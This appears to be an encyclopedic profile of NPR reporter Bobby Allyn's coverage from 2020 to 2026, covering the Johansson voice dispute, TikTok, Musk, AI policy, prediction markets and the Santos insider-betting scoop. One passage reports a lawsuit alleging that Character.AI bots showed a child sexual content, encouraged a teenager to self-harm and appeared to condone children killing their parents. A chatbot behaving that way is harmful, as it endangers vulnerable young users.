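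Johansson said Sky sounded so much like her that her closest friends could not tell the difference. Her lawyers sent two letters asking how OpenAI had made the voice, and she said the company then "reluctantly agreed" to take it down. Altman replied that another actress had voiced Sky, that OpenAI had cast her before anyone approached Johansson, and that the company had never intended a resemblance. He said OpenAI had paused the voice out of respect for Johansson, and he apologised for not communicating better.

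Allyn's web article for NPR that day, *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024), sets out both accounts clearly but overstates Altman's efforts when it says he had been "courting" Johansson "for months". Her statement describes one offer and one late attempt to revive it. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* goes further, describing negotiations that lasted most of a year. In *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel* (2024), Gerut calls Sky "essentially her vocal clone", which nobody had established.

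### Who had the statement, and when

Quartz printed the full text of Johansson's statement and said she had provided it exclusively to NPR, which was wrong or stopped being true within hours. ABC News attributed the same words to a statement her publicist gave ABC Audio (Bernabe and Thompson, 2024, *Scarlett Johansson reacts to OpenAI using similar voice to hers*). The journalist Yashar Ali also posted the statement and said the publicist had confirmed it.

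Pajiba, an entertainment site, reproduces Ali's post with a time of 6:32 pm on 20 May but no time zone. If that was Eastern time, Ali posted 44 minutes before the last update to NPR's article, at 7:16 pm. Allyn also posted the statement on X that day, but the copy in SlashFilm's *Scarlett Johansson Lashes Out At The AI Company Copying Her Best Performance* shows only the date, so it is unclear from these records whether he or Ali posted first. An hour after NPR's update, Gerut quoted a copy that people were already sharing on X, along with a reply from Altman sent to Fortune.

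Allyn later said on air that he had wondered what Johansson's representatives thought and had contacted them. Most likely, her publicist answered his question and gave the statement to other journalists the same evening. In its article, NPR claimed only to be the first to report the lawyers' letters and did not call the statement exclusive.

### From a post to the programmes

The post on X contained the statement and the comment "Wow". Allyn's web article added the lawyers' letters, Altman's reply and the earlier interview with Murati. It also quoted Berisha, who thought voices that express urgency or joy could make people attached to AI systems and might become addictive.

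On Tuesday 21 May, Steve Inskeep interviewed Allyn about the story on Morning Edition. Inskeep introduced him as the reporter who "broke the story about Johansson speaking out" and asked how OpenAI had explained itself. In the segment, *Scarlett Johansson demands answers about the voice for ChatGPT's personal assistant*, Allyn was less careful than he had been in print. He said that OpenAI had taken the voice down "completely" in response to the letters, which was close to Johansson's version, while the company called it a pause. He also said that the unnamed actress "of course" sounded like Johansson, although nobody had yet tested the voices.

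On 25 May, All Things Considered discussed the controversy with Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, who saw it as typical of an industry that believes its goals are too important for anyone to stop it. The interview commented on facts that Allyn and others had already reported. NPR's *Unpacking the OpenAI-Scarlett Johansson controversy* (2024) includes Johansson's complaint and Altman's statement that OpenAI had paused the voice out of respect for her, but does not mention Allyn.

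On 7 August 2020 the podcast Consider This released NPR's *President Trump Wants To Ban TikTok* (2020), an 11-minute episode on whether the app threatened national security. The episode notes credit Allyn's reporting on TikTok's role in the racial justice movement, which helped explain what Americans used the app for, but do not make clear whether he spoke in the episode. He had covered that subject two months earlier in WBOI's *TikTok Pivots From Dance Moves To A Racial Justice Movement* (2020). That story opens with a 20-year-old swimming instructor in Georgia who, after the police killing of George Floyd, had stopped posting dances and begun urging her followers to march.

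### Testing the voices

About a week after Johansson's statement, Allyn reported the results of a test that NPR had requested from Arizona State University's speech lab. The researchers, led by Berisha, used several AI models to compare audio of Sky from OpenAI's demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98 percent of the other voices were, according to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT*.

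That still leaves about a dozen actresses whose voices were at least as close to Sky's. The models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar to Sky than Johansson was. The researchers also estimated that the throat, mouth and nasal passages needed to produce each voice would be the same length for Sky and Johansson. But Sky's voice was slightly higher and less breathy than Johansson's, and more expressive, even compared with Johansson's performance in *Her*. Berisha concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

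The test supports Johansson's claim that people could reasonably hear her in Sky, but it also counts against the idea that OpenAI had simply copied her voice. It can't show whether the resemblance was deliberate, because a company could hire an actress who sounds like Johansson either to imitate her or just because it wanted a warm, friendly female voice.

Altman's two approaches to Johansson and his "her" post suggest that he liked the comparison, but the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hired Sky's actress months before he first contacted Johansson. If so, the actress was not a substitute hired after Johansson refused, though the casting team could still have wanted someone who sounded like the voice in the film. OpenAI said that Altman had not followed the casting closely and had left it to Murati. Allyn rightly wrote that it remained unknown whether Altman had ever privately suggested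 Johansson as a model.

### The Character.AI lawsuit

In December 2024 Allyn covered a federal lawsuit against Character.AI, which lets users talk to millions of invented characters, some based on celebrities and others on parents, girlfriends or therapists. The parents of two young Texans sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that the service had exposed a girl to sexual content from the age of nine and that a bot had encouraged a 17-year-old boy to harm himself. When the boy complained about limits on his screen time, a bot allegedly replied that it was sometimes not surprised by news of children killing their parents.

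The lawyers in the Texas suit had also sued Character.AI in October over the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida. Character.AI would not discuss the Texas suit but said it had a separate model for teenagers that made sensitive content less likely. Google stressed that it was a separate company, though it had reportedly spent nearly $3 billion to rehire Character.AI's founders and license its technology.

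The families' lawyers supplied the chat logs used as evidence. Users can edit a bot's replies, and edited replies are labeled. The lawyers said that none of the messages they cited had been edited. Allyn included that detail, but Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024) describes the harm to the children as fact in its first two paragraphs. He doesn't tell readers until the fourth paragraph that all of this comes from a complaint.

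### TikTok in 2024

Allyn covered much besides AI in these years. WNYC's list has four of his stories on TikTok and three on AI from March to 17 May 2024. Its entries for that spring end on that date, just before the Johansson story.

On 13 March 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or face a US ban. The next day Allyn discussed the Senate's likely response and how a sale might work on the NPR Politics Podcast, in *Is Time Ticking For TikTok?* (2024). President Biden signed a sale-or-ban law on 24 April, according to the Knight Institute at Columbia University. Fresh Air's *With a January ban looming, TikTok's future in the U.S* (2024) explained that the law gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell to a non-Chinese company. In early May Allyn reported on a creator who expected to lose her livelihood, and two days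 later he reported on TikTok's court challenge.

The challenge was harder to win than the one in 2020, when a judge found that Trump had exceeded his emergency powers, because this time Congress had passed a law. Allyn discussed the appeals court hearing on public television in September, in GBH's *TikTok fights DOJ in court over law that would ban app* (2024), and the court later upheld the law. In late December he returned to explain a request from Trump, now president-elect, in GBH's *Trump asks Supreme Court to delay TikTok ban. What's next?* (2024). Trump wanted time to negotiate a deal that would save the app, which he had tried to ban four years earlier.

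## AI, Musk and prediction markets, 2025 and 2026

Allyn left San Francisco before Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. An archived copy of his author page at WUSF, a public radio station in Tampa, listed him as based in Los Angeles on 21 May 2024, the day after he published Scarlett Johansson's statement about ChatGPT. NPR's biographies do not give the date of his move.

His current biography says he covers large technology companies, start-ups, social media, AI, surveillance and privacy, lawsuits over technology, and the culture of Silicon Valley. It omits prediction markets, the sites where people trade contracts that pay out according to real events, although they were his most frequent subject on station pages in 2026. The biography highlights his stories on TikTok's fight with regulators, the Holmes trial and Musk's takeover of Twitter. All three stories began before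 ChatGPT existed.

Many stations still carry an older biography that describes him as a business reporter in San Francisco. NHPR (2026), New Hampshire's public radio network, ran it with a story that April, and WAER in Syracuse still had it in mid-year. Stations seem to copy a biography once and rarely update it, so the older version is not evidence that he had returned.

### Musk in government

Early in 2025 Allyn joined the NPR team covering Trump's restructuring of the federal government. Elon Musk was running DOGE, a unit meant to help him keep a campaign promise to cut $2 trillion of federal spending. After questions about his role, the White House announced that Musk was a "special government employee", a temporary status. On the NPR Politics Podcast on 4 February, Allyn discussed what Musk had achieved so far.

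An NPR memo Roush published that May credits Allyn with two stories from these months. He reported on the State Department's abandoned attempt to buy Cybertrucks from Tesla, which Musk ran while working for the government. He and his colleague Emily Feng reported that Nvidia's chief executive had personally asked Trump for an exemption to sell advanced AI chips to China.

The memo also named John Ruwitch, who had reported on China for NPR since 2020, a technology correspondent in San Francisco. Allyn moved to a team called Power and Influence, where he continued to cover the technology industry's power over government.

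Allyn continued to cover Musk. In mid-2025 he reported on Musk's plan to spend less on politics after being Trump's biggest donor in 2024, and on Linda Yaccarino's resignation as chief executive of X. He also reported on how far the United States relied on Musk's companies for space travel and military operations, and why it would struggle to stop. In 2026 he covered a documentary about Musk by the Oscar-winning director Alex Gibney, and a legal notice in which Musk's attorney accused Gibney of defamation.

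### The AI stories of 2025

By the summer of 2025, Allyn's AI stories were more about how AI was affecting other businesses than about new chatbots. Illinois Public Media's page of his work from those months lists four of these stories.

One of Allyn's stories was about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Publishers said the summaries had caused dramatic falls in visits to their sites. The New York Times had feared in 2023 that ChatGPT would do the same. Allyn's story acknowledged that traffic rises and falls for many reasons. A drop after Google introduced the summaries therefore doesn't prove that they caused it. Testing that would require comparing searches that produce a summary with similar searches that don't.

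Another story drew on interviews with current and former employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta was automating more of its reviews of how its apps might cause real-world harm, and the employees feared that AI would end up making difficult judgments. Their inside knowledge of the company makes the warning worth hearing, but it was a prediction about what the automated reviews would miss.

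In July Trump signed an executive order telling technology companies to deal with what the White House called "woke AI". Allyn reported that future federal contracts could depend on how the companies responded. A company could then decline to change its models and lose only the government's business, but one that didn't want to maintain a separate model for the government might change the version everyone used.

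TikTok users and researchers had meanwhile noticed an unusual kind of deepfake that repeats a real creator's exact words in a different voice. Most deepfakes imitate a person's face or voice, so people who know that person have some chance of spotting them. These videos steal the script instead, so a viewer who has never seen the original has nothing to compare them with.

### An "AI Force" and an AI freeze

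On 19 September 2026 Trump said he would form an "AI Force", which he likened to Space Force, and appoint an AI czar. He still called fears about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026). Two days later, Morning Edition broadcast Allyn's story, *Trump says he'll create an AI task force* (2026). Allyn reported that Trump had not explained what the new body would look like and that technology industry experts were puzzled.

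The term "task force" in Allyn's headline may make the plan sound more modest than Trump's comparison to Space Force did. A task force is usually a temporary group of officials, while Space Force is a military branch that Congress had to create by law.

Allyn's next AI story, on 23 September, was about a possible "AI freeze". Critics argued that a slowdown among the largest companies could strengthen the frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, just as many others were trying to catch up. WUWF, a station in Pensacola, Florida, summarises the argument but does not name the critics or include a reply from supporters of a slowdown.

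Whether the critics are right depends on who would have to stop. If only the leading labs slowed down, their rivals would have time to catch up. A freeze would protect the leaders if it also bound the companies behind them, or if it led to rules that only a rich company could afford to follow. Someone who wants a slowdown for safety reasons could accept this and still think the added safety justified a more concentrated industry.

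### The turn to prediction markets

Allyn's focus shifted to prediction markets sometime between mid-2025 and spring 2026. None of the ten stories on Illinois Public Media's mid-2025 page is about them, but they are the subject of four of the five April and May 2026 stories on *Stories by Bobby Allyn* from KVCR, a station in southern California.

A typical contract on a site such as Kalshi or Polymarket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents implies that traders put the chance at roughly 30 percent. Anyone who knows the event will happen, or can make it happen, can buy at 30 cents and earn 70 cents on each contract, at the expense of whoever took the other side.

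Allyn reported on both kinds of advantage that spring. On 16 April he covered an analysis of a Polymarket trader who had made $300,000 betting on President Biden's pardons. A week later he reported that the authorities had charged a US soldier with using classified information to bet on the removal of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The same day he wrote about French police who suspected tampering with a weather device after an odd bet on Polymarket. When a contract depends on an instrument's reading, tampering with the instrument can decide the bet. None of the headlines mentions a conviction. The large winnings on the pardons are suspicious, but they could also have come from a good guess.

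In May, Allyn and Eliana Morales Gil looked for Polymarket's headquarters in Panama, which the headline called "elusive". His later stories covered people who lose money on prediction markets. Experts told him that gambling addicts were relapsing on these markets while the companies avoided state consumer protections. The companies say their contracts are financial products under federal law, which would exempt them from state gambling rules. Allyn also covered a petition asking the Supreme Court to take a case with large consequences for the industry.

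### The George Santos scoop

Allyn's best-known story on prediction markets was about George Santos, a former congressman who had pleaded guilty to wire fraud and identity theft and left prison when Trump commuted his sentence. Early in 2026, Allyn reported that the Justice Department was investigating Santos over bets on whether he would attend that year's State of the Union address. On 5 September 2026, Allyn described how he got the story in an interview with the NPR host Joel Rose, *Covering the wild world of prediction markets*.

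Allyn often talked to current and former Kalshi employees. One mentioned that the authorities were investigating someone and that Kalshi didn't want to discuss it. Asked for a name, the source would say only that the person had once held elected office and had wanted to attend an event where Trump was speaking.

With that information, Allyn went through all of Kalshi's attendance markets, in which people bet on whether someone will turn up at an event, until he found one for the State of the Union. He searched for that market on Discord, a chat service, and found traders complaining that they had lost a lot of money. Santos had given the impression that he was going, and they had learned only at the last minute that he wasn't there. Allyn called his source back and offered Santos's name, which the source confirmed.

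The reply was weak evidence because it came from the person who had supplied the hint. Allyn then contacted officials at the Justice Department and at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees these markets. Both told him they had opened an investigation in recent weeks. This gave him confirmation from outside Kalshi, and NPR published the story.

According to Allyn, investigators found that Santos had posted videos about how excited he was to attend while betting on Kalshi that he would not. He made nearly $18,000. If that is right, the videos would have both concealed his plans and encouraged other people to bet that he would attend, making the opposite bet cheaper for him.

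In the week of the interview, Kalshi fined Santos more than $71,000, about four times his profit, and banned him for life, its first permanent ban for insider trading. The company said Santos had not cooperated with its inquiry. Its decision supports the substance of Allyn's scoop but is not a court ruling.

After the first story came out, Allyn answered a call from a blocked number. He said the caller was Santos, who shouted at him, threatened him with "a gun in your face" if he kept digging, and hung up. When Allyn texted and emailed him about the call, Santos immediately denied making the threat and accused Allyn of inventing it. Allyn told Rose that he had taken notes throughout the call and knew exactly what he had heard. He did not mention a recording, so the public evidence consists of his account and notes, and Santos's denial.

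Allyn hesitated to write about the call. A violent threat from a former congressman seemed newsworthy to him, but he thought Santos wanted attention and a story would give it to him. Most of the more experienced journalists he consulted, at NPR and elsewhere, advised him to publish, because a reporter shouldn't hide a threat made over his work and because Santos had probably done the same to others. The second reason was a guess, and nothing in the interview supports it. Allyn published a short essay that far more people read than had read the report on the investigation, so his worry about giving Santos attention was reasonable, even if the advice was sound.

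Allyn said he was now part of the story. On air he called Santos "a master manipulator" and said he had no plans to write about him again soon, but WUWF's page of his work includes a report on the ban from that same week. When Musk threatened NPR's Twitter account in 2023, Allyn had emails as evidence, and NPR published a note on how it had edited the story. A similar note would have been useful here, since Allyn was in a personal dispute with the man he was covering.

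### Fears about the midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first major US elections since prediction markets became so popular. Allyn told Rose that election security specialists were worried about three kinds of abuse. Someone could spread a false story online, wait for the odds to move and sell at a profit. Election workers, or people close to them, could bet on a race and then delay or distort the count. Campaigns could trade on private polls or early returns. He had already seen a milder version of this last problem when the sites suspended candidates for betting on themselves.

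Most of this was still hypothetical in September. Allyn described the corrupt election worker as a hypothetical, and he had reported that a recent stunt with fake polls may not have been an attempt to rig the markets.

He also explained that the CFTC had long opposed election betting because it considered the markets easy to manipulate and thought people should not vote for profit. He said regulators held that position until Trump's second term. That is a fair account of the regulators, but a federal appeals court had let Kalshi's election contracts go ahead in October 2024, before Trump won.

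### Counting the AI stories

Station pages allow an estimate of how much of Allyn's work was about AI. In the table, an entry counts as an AI story if its headline or summary is mainly about an AI system, an AI company or the effects of AI. Prediction markets have their own column.

| Period | Station | AI | Prediction markets | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to August 2021 | WNYC | 0 | 0 | 20 |
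| August to November 2021 | WNYC | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| November 2021 to January 2022 | WNYC | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| May to October 2022 | WNYC | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| November 2022 to 18 January 2023 | WNYC | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 19 January to March 2023 | WNYC | 11 | 0 | 20 |
| May to July 2023 | WNYC | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| July to October 2023 | WNYC | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| October to December 2023 | WNYC | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 29 December 2023 to 17 May 2024 | WNYC | 5 | 0 | 19 |
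| Mid-2025 | Illinois Public Media | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| April and May 2026 | KVCR | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Early December 2026 | WUWF | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Early December 2026 | WUSF | 2 | 5 | 10 |

AI stories made up more than half of the entries only once, in the weeks when Microsoft and Google were rushing chatbots into their search engines. Even that share was partly due to repetition, because WNYC often lists the web and radio versions of a story separately. If each story is counted once, six of about 14 were on AI. From May 2023 to May 2024, the share settled at roughly a quarter.

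Some entries could be counted or left out. The mid-2025 figure rises to five if it includes a lawsuit accusing a popular service of recording private conversations. The figure for July to October 2023 doubles to eight if it includes the stories on face search engines and on Worldcoin, a company that scans people's eyes to confirm they are human.

The later lists are too short to show whether AI coverage really fell. If the mid-2025 and WUWF lists were random draws from an unchanged mix of stories, a gap at least as large as four against one would occur about 30 percent of the time. Under the same assumption, the rise in prediction market stories from none to six would occur only about 1 percent of the time. However, news does not arrive at random, and two of WUWF's six entries are about Santos.

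Stations also choose which stories they carry. WUWF and WUSF share eight entries, but only WUSF lists the story on Trump's AI Force. Together they list 12 different stories, two on AI and six on prediction markets. There are also gaps between the lists, including one from the summer of 2025 to April 2026. The figures cover only Allyn's work, so they don't measure NPR's interest in AI. From May 2025, Ruwitch was covering the technology industry from San Francisco, and he may have reported some AI stories that Allyn might once have done.
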